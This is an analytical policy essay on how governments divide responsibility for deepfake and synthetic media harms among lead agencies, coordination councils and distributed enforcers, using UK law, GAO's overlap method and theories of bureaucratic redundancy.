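# Assigning responsibility for synthetic media harms: lead agencies, coordination councils and distributed enforcement

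## Synthetic media harms and three ways to assign responsibility

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI generates or alters. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. People use deepfakes to make false sexual images of women and children, steal money, mislead voters and deceive the public of another country. Different laws, if any, apply to each use, and each law has its own enforcer, such as a police force, data protection authority, financial regulator or election office. An enforcer's mandate is the set of duties and powers the law gives it. Governments have to decide which body answers for which harm, and what should happen when two bodies can take the same case or none can.

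### Four harms

Sexual deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers intimate or sexual images, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. The victim is the person shown, usually a woman or girl. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked one woman in fourteen to deepfake pornography, compared with one man in five hundred. Copies spread fast, so recent laws set short deadlines for removing them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, contrast EU law, which sets no removal deadline, with new British and American rules that give platforms 48 hours. The legal basis for action is mainly criminal law on intimate images, alongside platform regulation and data protection law. If the person shown is a child, the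 much stricter law on child sexual abuse material applies.

Fraud and impersonation have two victims, the person who loses money and the person whose face or voice the scammer uses. Ntow (2025), in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance*, gives an example of each. Scammers in Hong Kong impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup and took $25 million. A doctor found a fabricated video of himself giving medical advice, tried to contact its creator, and was blocked. Money is hard to recover once a transfer clears, so intervention is most useful before payment, when a bank, phone company or advertising platform can still stop the scam. Schiffrin and Marwick, in a brief for the research institute Data & Society, found that governments rely on online safety rules, financial regulation, telecommunications law, consumer protection and criminal enforcement, with weak coordination among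 the enforcers.

Election deception harms both the targeted candidate and the voters, and a correction that arrives after polling day changes no votes. Some legislatures have put the rules into election law, as Texas did with the deepfake provision in its Election Code. Most democracies give political speech strong legal protection, so officials have less room to order the removal of an election deepfake than of a forged nude.

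Foreign disinformation, unlike domestic election deception, comes from a foreign state or someone working for one, whom domestic prosecutors can rarely reach. The victim is a whole public, or a government. In *Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations*, Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues (2025) consider two especially fast-moving cases, a forged civil defence alert and a fake video of a national leader declaring war. They read 32 laws, bills and policy documents from the G7 countries, the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, and found none with a concrete plan for deepfakes that mislead people in a natural disaster or help to start a conflict. They collected the documents in late 2024, before much of the recent legislation. They also concentrated on texts about deepfakes and AI, so general emergency or national security law may cover some of these cases.

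The categories overlap. A sexual deepfake of a politician is intimate image abuse, and it can also drive her out of politics. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the German organisation HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

### One image, from developer to victim

Suppose a man takes a colleague's photograph from her employer's website and turns it into a fake nude. The United Kingdom is a useful example because its Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, covers most of what happens to such an image.

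A synthetic image starts with whoever trained the model. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a ban on AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. A company that only stores such a model for a customer commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. Developers of general-purpose models also answer to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, for how they use personal data.

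A nudify tool turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. The 2026 Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer one. The police enforce this offence, with guidance from the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October. If the man used a general chatbot instead, the position is less clear. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services that connect users with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet generally fall outside that Act unless users can share them with each other on the service or the images are pornographic. For pornographic images, the Act requires age checks to keep children away, but these do not protect the woman in the picture. Ofcom (2026) therefore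 announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Technology Secretary can now extend the regime to chatbots by regulation, but as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) points out, the 2026 Act only lays the groundwork.

The man has committed an offence by creating the image, and commits another if he shares it or threatens to. The seriousness of the first offence varies widely by country. In England and Wales, only magistrates' courts can try it, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In South Korea, creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and watching one carries up to three. Australian federal law punishes transmission with up to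 six years, or up to seven if the offender also made the image.

Once he posts the image, the platform must take it down within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom also expects platforms to run hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, or to show that another method works equally well. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) gave firms until the end of the month to comply and warned of fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue. Ofcom acts against the company over its systems, while the police deal with the man. But a company that defies an Ofcom decision about intimate images also commits a crime.

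Search engines in the UK have the same 48 hours to make the image impossible to find through their results. The EU has no equivalent rule. When Shultz and colleagues searched the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in late September 2026, Google still returned results for ten of them from CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized in June. Nudify tools also depend on app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, and the same researchers want the EU to place due-diligence duties on all of these companies.

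The colleague has to start most of this herself. Her report to the platform starts the 48 hours. She can ask the Revenge Porn Helpline for advice and use StopNCII.org, which makes a fingerprint of the image on her own device so that participating platforms can block it. If a court convicts the man, it can order him to delete the image. Someone under 18 would use a separate service, Report Remove. In the EU she could also rely on the right to erasure in data protection law, but Shultz and colleagues write that this right works "one URL and one person at a time".

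### The work that a state has to assign

The same chain involves six functions, and a state can give each to a different body. The table shows how the UK divides them for sexual deepfakes.

| Function | What the work consists of | Who does it in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Statutes, regulations, codes of practice | Parliament and ministers; Ofcom for the codes |
| Receiving reports | Taking complaints and passing them on | Platforms, police, the Revenge Porn Helpline; the Internet Watch Foundation for child abuse images |
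| Ordering removal | Binding instructions to delete or block | Ofcom, in decisions against companies; courts, after a conviction |
| Investigating companies | Demanding evidence, imposing fines | Ofcom and the ICO |
| Prosecuting people | Gathering evidence, bringing charges | Police and the Crown Prosecution Service |
| Supporting victims | Advice and help with getting images removed | The Revenge Porn Helpline; Report Remove for children |

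A body that receives reports often has no power to order anything. The Revenge Porn Helpline can advise victims and press platforms on their behalf, but it cannot compel platforms to act. Ofcom has that power, but it tells the public to report images to the platform first. It therefore matters whether any public body has a duty to look for cases without waiting for a complaint. Shultz and colleagues argue that EU regulators should act on their own initiative, because images have often spread before victims discover them.

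### Lead agencies, councils and distributed enforcement

Governments have three basic ways to divide these functions. In the lead-agency model, one body has primary responsibility for a class of harms and others support it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, for example, takes complaints about intimate images, including synthetic ones, and can order their removal. In the coordination-council model, separate regulators align their work through a standing forum but keep their own powers. An example is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where Ofcom and the ICO sit with the competition and financial regulators. In the distributed model, several bodies each enforce their own law against part of the problem, whether or not any rules allocate cases among them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces platforms' duty to remove NCII, federal prosecutors charge the people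 who post it, and states apply their own laws.

Real systems mix the three models. In the UK, Ofcom is in effect the lead agency for how platforms handle sexual deepfakes. It also belongs to a coordination council, but it has no part in prosecuting the people who make the deepfakes. Australia has a lead agency for removal but leaves criminal offences to police and prosecutors. The labels are therefore more accurate when applied to a particular harm and function than to a whole country.

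### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

A gap is a harm, an actor or a stage of a harm that no authority has both the duty and the power to deal with. Before the 2026 Act, British police could arrest someone for making or possessing AI-generated images of child abuse, but the law did not cover models tuned specifically to produce them.

An overlap exists when two or more bodies have power over the same conduct. After users of the social media platform X spread sexual images made with Grok, Ofcom investigated X's handling of illegal content and the ICO investigated the use of personal data by X and xAI. This overlap does not force X to break one rule to obey another.

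Conflicting mandates are overlapping duties that require incompatible things of a company or push agencies towards opposed outcomes. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a policy note from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says developers could not directly test whether their models would produce such material, because producing it is a crime in every context. Child safety policy called for the test but criminal law forbade it, so most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a power for ministers to authorise selected developers and charities to run the tests.

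### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

The number of cases grew quickly. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports a study across 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These totals depend partly on where the analysts looked. Reports from children also increased. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that involved images the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

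Estimates for adults need more care. Shultz and colleagues linked 50 MEPs to deepfake pornography, including about one in six female MEPs, but found manipulated images still online for only eight. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. Many of the remaining hits were search results for content that was no longer available or may never have existed.

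Fraud figures vary even more. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints that year, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of all losses in its internet crime report. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that the FBI thinks the true figure could be higher. Tech Policy Press' *How to regulate deepfake financial fraud* repeats Deloitte's projection that AI-driven banking fraud in the US will reach about $40 billion by 2027. The FBI figure includes only victims who complained and mentioned AI, and Deloitte's is a forecast, so neither measures how much deepfake fraud there is now.

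Legislatures responded with new offences and removal duties, including the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 and a planned EU ban on nudify apps, and each new duty needed an enforcer. Shultz found that parliamentarians in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than those in countries without them, and blames weak enforcement. The comparison is inconclusive, since several of the laws were less than two years old and some parliaments may have legislated because the abuse was already common. But Shultz's account of Italy's offence, created in October 2025, shows how a law can miss most of those involved. Prosecutors can act only when the victim complains, and only against the person who spread the image, so the tool's makers face no risk under it.

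## Mapping harms and existing powers to find gaps

Before a government reassigns responsibility for synthetic media harms, it needs to know who holds it now. A table is enough to show this. Each row is one harm at one stage, such as the making of a sexual deepfake or its appearance on a social network. Each column is a function the state has to assign, such as investigating companies, ordering removal or prosecuting offenders. In each cell, the analyst writes a body and the legal power it would use, with the section of the statute if possible. The body's name alone is too vague because its powers can vary by type of company. Ofcom, for example, has wide powers over a social network, different ones over a phone company and almost none over some chatbots.

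The analyst then marks each empty cell as a possible gap and each cell with two or more names as an overlap. Some cells name a body that has a duty but no usable power, perhaps because the law has not come into force or the body cannot enforce it against the company. These also need a mark, and they are easy to miss because they are filled in.

The rows of the map have to be harms, because a map built from a list of agencies will leave out any harm that no agency handles. The rows also have to be narrow. If "sexual deepfakes" were a single row, Ofcom would be listed as covering it, and the map would not show that Ofcom cannot act on some of the tools that make them.

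### Telling useful overlap from harmful overlap

Having several agencies work on one problem may be useful or wasteful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had to judge such cases every year since 2010, when Congress told it to report on programmes with duplicate goals or activities. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), its guide for auditors and policymakers, explains its method.

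In GAO's terms, fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they do the same thing or provide the same service to the same people. GAO's "overlap" is broader than shared legal power, since two agencies can overlap by serving similar people under separate laws. None of these terms is a criticism, and an analyst who finds an overlap still has to work out its effects.

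GAO's method has four steps. Analysts identify the programmes and how they relate to each other, list the possible good and bad effects, and check those effects against evaluations before proposing to merge, cut or coordinate anything. To sort good effects from bad, GAO asks whether roles are clear, whether the agencies together reach everyone they should, and whether they work at cross-purposes. It also asks whether the overlap was deliberate, for instance to fill a gap or try a new method, and whether that reason still holds. If the effects are mostly good, analysts can leave the arrangement alone and look for savings.

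GAO's 2014 work on consumer product safety has an example of each kind. GAO sent a questionnaire to the eight federal agencies that shared the field and interviewed officials and industry groups. Some hand-held infant carriers also serve as car seats, so both the road safety agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate them. The agencies reported that combining their expertise gave more complete oversight. They were judging their own arrangement, so this is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be. For some recreational boating equipment, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Commission was responsible. Coast Guard officials said they worked with the Commission informally when the need arose, which was seldom, and GAO concluded that some unsafe products might go unregulated. A map of agency powers would show this equipment as an overlap even though it could be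 a gap in practice.

GAO wrote the guide mainly for spending programmes, and its three terms all describe areas where agencies are already at work, so it is better suited to finding excess activity than gaps. The results also depend on how analysts define a programme. In 2012 GAO counted 209 federal programmes for science and technology education in 13 agencies. A year later, an administration committee using a different definition counted 252 in 11 agencies.

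### Four cases in the United Kingdom

The table below applies the method to four cases in the UK, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Action against companies | Stopping or undoing the harm | Action against the offender | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standalone chatbot makes a sexual image of an adult | ICO, under data protection law; Ofcom, only for age checks on pornography | Courts, by deletion order after a conviction (not in force in August 2026) | Police, for creating or requesting the image | Gap in online safety law, which the ICO partly covers |
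| Someone posts the image on a social network | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act; ICO, under data protection law | Platform, within 48 hours of a report | Police, for sharing the image | Overlap; gap for disputed reports |
| A cloned voice asks for money by phone | Ofcom, for phone companies; financial regulators, for banks | Phone company or bank, before the money moves | Police, for fraud | Divided by sector; gap for the voice-cloning tool |
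| A scam advert shows a fake celebrity | Ofcom, for the largest platforms; Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for unauthorised investment promotions | Platform, by removing the advert | Police, for fraud; FCA, for the promotion | Duty without usable power until Ofcom's code takes effect |

#### A standalone chatbot makes a sexual image

Ofcom's statement on Grok of 3 February 2026 sets out the legal test behind the chatbot gap. A chatbot falls entirely outside the Online Safety Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Most large chatbots do not meet all three conditions, but the Act still covers only part of what they do. The provider of a chatbot that searches the web has duties on illegal content for its search results, but none for an image the chatbot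 makes by itself in a private conversation.

Ofcom's powers therefore depend on how the product works, even when two cases involve the same offence and the same victim. Ofcom must first ask whether the chatbot has a search function or a share button, whereas a regulator for the harm would ask what the image shows.

The ICO does not face this problem, because data protection law applies to what a company does with information about a person, whatever features the product has. The ICO's investigation of X and xAI covers how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had safeguards to prevent harmful manipulated images. Data protection law therefore gives the ICO power over a company that Ofcom could not reach, but that power is narrower than a duty to prevent illegal content. For example, an image of an invented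 child may involve no real person's data.

The police can now act against a person who asks an AI tool to make an intimate image of someone without their consent. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* explains that section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request such an image. The new offences took effect on 6 February 2026. Sharing such an image, or threatening to, was already a crime under changes made by the Online Safety Act in 2023. So when people used Grok to undress women in images in January, the police could act against those who posted the results, but the new offences did not cover anyone who made an image that month without sharing it. For sexual images of children, possession was already a crime however the image was made.

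#### The same image on a social network

Once the man posts the image, Ofcom, the ICO and the police each have power over part of what happened. By GAO's tests this looks like useful overlap, because their roles are fairly clear and they do not work against each other.

Even with three public bodies, this row has a gap. If the platform rejects the woman's report, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives her a fast-track complaint, but that complaint goes to the platform itself. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints and uses them only to judge whether a service is doing enough. Unless she goes to court, nobody outside the company will decide whether her image should come down.

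#### A cloned voice on the phone

Suppose a scammer copies a man's voice from a video and phones his mother to ask for money. The Online Safety Act would do little to help her, because an ordinary phone call is not a user-to-user or search service, and the Act exempts live one-to-one voice calls even when they are made through an app. Ofcom also regulates phone companies under telecoms law, and its rules require them, where they can, to block calls that display an invalid number. Those rules don't cover the voice on the call, so a scammer with a valid number gets through.

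The financial rules apply when the victim sends the money. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most people whom scammers trick into transferring money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, although they don't hear the call. If the police can find the caller, they can charge him with fraud.

Few of the powers in this row reach the company that cloned the voice. The ICO could examine its handling of an identifiable person's voice, but the offences on creating deepfakes and supplying the tools cover only intimate images, so the son has no deepfake offence to report either. GAO would also ask whether the agencies can measure the whole effort, which looks doubtful here. Phone companies see calls, banks see payments and the police see complaints, so a rise in voice cloning could appear in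 three sets of figures without anyone connecting them.

#### A scam advert with a fake celebrity

The Online Safety Act gives platforms a specific duty on only one kind of deepfake fraud, which is fraudulent adverts. Wiggin's *Fraudulent Advertising* explains that sections 38 and 39 apply to Category 1 and Category 2A services, broadly the largest social networks and search engines. Ofcom first had to publish a register of these services, which it did in July 2026 after a long delay, along with a draft code on scam adverts. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reports that the draft contains nearly 40 measures, including bans on advertisers who post scams and steps to stop them from opening new accounts. Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October, and Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* gives mid-2027 as the latest date for the final version. In December the Home Office and the Treasury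 backed the proposals, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

In December 2026 the cell has a regulator, a statutory duty and a list of companies, but the rules that would make the duty enforceable are still in draft. A celebrity whose face is used to sell a fake investment can complain to the platform, and the FCA can act against anyone who promotes investments without permission. The scammer is often abroad, so the platform that took payment for the advert has a better chance of stopping it.

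Scammers could also exploit the limits of the draft code, which Ofcom says covers paid adverts but not user posts or unsponsored search results. If the same fake video appears as an ordinary post, the platform's general duties on illegal content apply instead. GAO found a similar split in product safety, where the responsible agency could change with how or where people used a product. Ofcom enforces both sets of duties, so the split need not be harmful, but a platform could have weaker checks on either adverts or posts, and smaller services have no scam-advert duty at all.

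### Parliament's repair

Parliament considered two ways to close the chatbot gap. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to create a new crime, which Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, described as a duty on companies to assess and reduce the risks of their chatbots, with up to five years in prison for breaches. The government instead wanted a power to amend the Online Safety Act later, and offered the Lords a progress report by the end of the year.

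Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for the offence, called this "process, not action" in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She argued that the government's regulations would not cover enforcement or redress, leaving parents and children with nowhere to go. Lord Hanson, for the government, replied that its approach would keep the rules coherent under a single Act. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that the Lords voted by 121 to 115 on 16 April not to insist on the offence, so the Crime and Policing Act does not make it a crime to run an unsafe chatbot.

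Section 248 contains the power that the government wanted, and it has been in force since April. It covers any internet service that can generate AI content. Regulations under it can give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines, so Kidron's objection about enforcement does not apply to the Act as passed. Her point about redress is stronger, because the duties listed in section 248 include complaints procedures within the company but no outside body to decide individual complaints. Under such regulations, the woman whose report a platform rejects, or a parent whose complaint about a chatbot is rejected, would be dealing with a better regulated company but still could not get an independent decision.

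The power also covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", though this got less attention. These offences, listed in the Online Safety Act, include fraud, so ministers could use the power to place duties on voice-cloning tools, which the map shows as a gap.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how it should use the power, announced by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Because the government has not laid draft regulations, section 249 also requires it to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December. Until the regulations take effect,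 the gap in the first row of the table will remain, more than a year after the Grok images exposed it.

Parliament moved faster on nudify tools. The offence in section 99 of the 2026 Act, in force since 29 June, carries up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing for use in creating such images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. Directors who consent to the offence also commit it. An app that advertises undressing clearly meets the test. A general chatbot with weak filters is a harder case because its maker supplies it for many purposes, and the courts will have to decide which chatbots the offence covers.

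### When a full cell is empty in practice

A map of harms and powers can mislead most when every cell is filled, so a first check is whether each law is in force. The ban on AI models made to produce child abuse images carries up to five years in prison, but the UK government acknowledged in May 2026 that the models were not yet illegal. Its August text of the Act still listed two provisions as not in force: the ban and the power to make a convicted offender delete an image. Even after it starts, that power will not be available for earlier offences. An analyst who filled in the table from the Act's headings would miss both gaps.

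Getting evidence is a separate problem. Ofcom can send companies binding requests for information. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not answering one, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. Chatbots make this power more important because their output may exist only in the company's records and on one person's device, whereas other users can see and report a post on a social network. DCMS observes that chatbots talk to one person in private, which makes harm harder for regulators to find. Ofcom therefore needs the right to demand records from every service it is supposed to supervise.

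Investigators may also need to test a tool, which could itself be a crime. The nudify-tool offence has a defence for Ofcom's staff and people who help them with online safety work, and another for preventing and investigating crime. The table should record such defences next to the powers, since a regulator that cannot lawfully examine a tool will struggle to prove what the tool does.

Many of the companies and offenders are abroad. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign services with links to the UK, and any regulations that extend it to foreign AI services must require an equivalent link. If a company ignores Ofcom, a court can order other businesses to stop providing services to it or to block access to its site. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

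Criminal law reaches less far overseas. According to the UK government's text, section 99 extends the nudify-tool offence to acts committed abroad by UK nationals and companies formed under UK law. The extension does not cover any other developer who works entirely overseas, even if British schoolchildren use the app. Prosecutors might argue that supplying an app to someone in England is an act in England, but they would still have to find the developer and bring them to court. Section 243 may help a little with evidence by letting ministers implement international agreements on sharing information between law enforcement bodies, but only if the other country signs one.

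The statutes also don't show how many people are available to enforce them. Ofcom said in February that online safety investigations typically take months, and each new duty adds to the queue. Ofcom's funding can grow with its workload because regulated companies pay it fees, and section 248 of the UK government's Act allows regulations to charge AI services as well. Police forces collect no such fees from nudify apps or their users, so the offence of creating an intimate deepfake could bring a large number of cases to the same detectives who already deal with sharing, threats and fraud.

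An analyst can deal with these problems by adding four entries to each cell: the date the power took effect, the means of getting evidence, the reach over foreign companies, and the number of staff assigned. The first three are mostly found in the law. The analyst has to ask the agencies about staffing, as GAO did with its questionnaire on product safety, and should also ask how many cases are open and how long they take to close.

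## What theories of overlapping agencies predict

A map of powers shows where two agencies can take the same case, but not whether the second agency catches what the first misses, leaves the work to the first, or gets in its way. Scholars of government have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens, mostly by studying American federal agencies, where shared powers are normal. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how those agencies work together, cites a finding by Farhang and Yaver (2016) that the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies.

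### Redundancy as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau challenged early public administration scholars' view that duplication was waste. His 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could use other features of the aircraft, which had more than it needed on a normal day. Landau thought governments could protect themselves in the same way by giving a task to more than one agency. He also thought duplication helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he warned that an organisation without redundancy could not detect its own errors.

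Jonathan Bendor quantified the insurance argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985). Jason Marisam repeats Bendor's example of a car's brakes in *Duplicative Delegations* (Administrative Law Review, 2011). If each of two brake circuits fails one time in ten, and a fault in one doesn't affect the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces this to one time in a thousand.

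The same calculation applies to agencies. Suppose one agency catches 70% of unlawful deepfakes. A second agency that is equally good and works independently catches 70% of those the first missed, so 9% escape both (0.3 × 0.3). Comparing their files would also show roughly how much each one misses. If there are 1,000 cases, each agency finds 700, and 490 appear in both sets of files. The second agency found 490 of the first agency's 700 cases, or 70%, so it probably found about 70% of all cases. Since it found 700, the total is about 1,000. A single agency could not make this estimate from its own files.

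These results hold only if the agencies find cases independently, but agencies often rely on the same source, which for sexual deepfakes is usually the victim. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 victims tell nobody, and each agency still finds 700 cases, all among the other 850. About 18% of cases now escape both agencies, almost twice the earlier figure. Comparing their files would put the total at 850, so the agencies would not know about the 150 unreported cases. A second agency that searches for cases itself is therefore more useful than one that waits for complaints.

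Redundancy also increases mistaken removals. If each agency mistakenly orders the removal of 5% of lawful posts, and either can act alone, almost 10% of lawful posts come down. If both must agree, only 0.25% come down, but the agencies also remove only 49% of the unlawful posts (0.7 × 0.7). The insurance argument is strongest where missing a case does more damage than a mistaken removal, as with intimate images, and weaker for political speech.

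### Agencies that leave the work to each other

Bendor's calculation also assumes that an agency works just as hard after it gains a partner. The political scientist Michael Ting dropped that assumption in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). In the model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies then choose their own effort, and they may want a different policy from the principal's. Enforcement takes money and staff, but every agency that cares about the problem benefits when any of them solves it, so each has a reason to let the others do the work, which economists call free-riding.

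Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies do not share its aims, since a second agency is a hedge against the first. It helps less when one agency roughly shares those aims, and free-riding can then make several agencies less effective than one. The table shows how this could happen with the agencies from the earlier example, and what happens when some cases fall outside both mandates.

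| Arrangement | Calculation | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| One agency that catches 70% | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| Two independent agencies that each catch 70% | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Two independent agencies that each relax and catch 40% | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| One agency that catches 70%, with 20% of cases outside its mandate | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) | 44% |
| Two agencies that each catch 70%, with the same 20% outside both mandates | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.09) | 27.2% |

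Two relaxed agencies can miss more cases than one diligent agency, even though the government pays for both. To match the single agency, each of the two has to catch at least 45% of cases. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for deepfakes, but it shows how far each agency's effort can fall before two agencies catch fewer cases than one.

Ting's result depends on what agencies want. An agency that only cares whether somebody solves the problem will free-ride, but agencies also want credit, budgets and territory. The Federalist Society, an American legal association, describes an example in *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction*. Two federal regulators, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, went to court over which of them had jurisdiction, rather than leaving the work to each other. With synthetic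 media, several regulators may want to investigate a famous platform, while none is eager to take up one woman's complaint about one image on an obscure site.

### Overlap and underlap

Nearly three-quarters of the 27.2% in the table are cases outside both mandates. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, called this kind of gap "underlap" in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2007).

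Gersen thinks a legislature can make good use of overlap between agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, place him among scholars who argue that shared powers can create productive competition. An agency that could lose cases or money to a rival has a reason to show results, and the legislature can compare the two agencies. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, also treats jurisdiction as a means of control. In that model the legislature sees only a noisy outcome, not what agencies do, so it steers them through their jurisdictions and budgets.

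Marisam disputes an assumption behind both arguments, that legislators draw boundaries on purpose. He argues that most "duplicative delegations", separate provisions that could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies, arise by accident. Congress writes broad powers to keep agencies flexible, then adds new laws without reconciling them with the old ones. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate all food and drink labels, while another agency has its own power over alcohol labels. Gaps can arise by accident too. Ofcom lacks power over some chatbots because of how the Online Safety Act classifies services, and the Act dates from before most people had used a chatbot to make an image.

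Gaps in mandates, whatever their origin, limit how much extra agencies can help. Adding a third diligent agency with the same boundaries as the first two would cut missed cases from 27.2% to 22.2%. Extending the two existing mandates to the 20% of cases that neither covers would cut missed cases to 9%, if the agencies caught the new cases as often as the old ones. A single diligent agency with a complete mandate would miss 30%, almost as few as the two agencies with the gap.

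### Secondary goals

An agency may also give little attention to a clear mandate. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber argued that agencies with several goals tend to underperform on the secondary ones, especially when these are hard to measure or conflict with the main mission. Addressing synthetic media harms is often a secondary goal. A data protection authority may spend most of its time on security breaches and company databases, and an election office exists mainly to run elections.

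Biber's argument is a reason for caution about giving all responsibilities to one large agency. Marisam describes how Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, moving in the Coast Guard from the Department of Transportation and part of the Agriculture Department's inspection service. Both kept duties that had little to do with security, and now had to coordinate them with their former departments.

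One remedy is to have a second agency defend the neglected goal. *The More the Merrier* (Biber 2012) describes two ways to do this. In the "agency as lobbyist" model, which J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman developed, one agency comments on another's decisions. Fish and wildlife agencies used this role to make FERC give more attention to fish when licensing hydroelectric dams. In the "agency as regulator" model, the second agency has a veto. For example, the US Fish and Wildlife Service can in effect stop other agencies' projects that threaten an endangered species.

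A company that wants to block action by two agencies has to win over only one if that agency holds a veto, but both if each can act alone. A veto therefore suits cases where the danger is that government does too much, such as removing political speech, and independent powers suit cases where it may do too little.

Lobbying by another agency can be weak. Freeman and Rossi point out that officials may treat consultation as a formality, and that federal agencies writing environmental impact statements typically do not have to answer other agencies' comments directly. Comments also tend to arrive after the main choices are settled. A veto is stronger, but the agency that holds it has its own narrow mission and may neglect everything outside it. Biber thinks the value of overlap depends on the agencies' goals and internal cultures, the policy field and the politics of the day.

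### Agencies that step back

Marisam argues that agencies with duplicative powers usually give way to one another. If they used all the duplicative powers that Congress has given them, companies would face constant conflict. The Federal Railroad Administration dropped workplace safety standards when public comments convinced it that they duplicated those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined "pesticide" to exclude food packaging treated with pesticides, which left the packaging to the FDA.

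New technology disturbs the division of authority between agencies. FERC had long licensed hydropower, mostly inland, while the Interior Department handled offshore energy projects. When companies began to plan wave power stations in the ocean, both agencies claimed authority over them. The companies complained, senators questioned officials at a hearing, and the agencies signed an agreement a few weeks later. Three agencies had similar disputes over genetically modified organisms in the 1980s, until a White House working group divided the work among them in 1986. Generative AI is disrupting the boundaries between regulators in much the same way.

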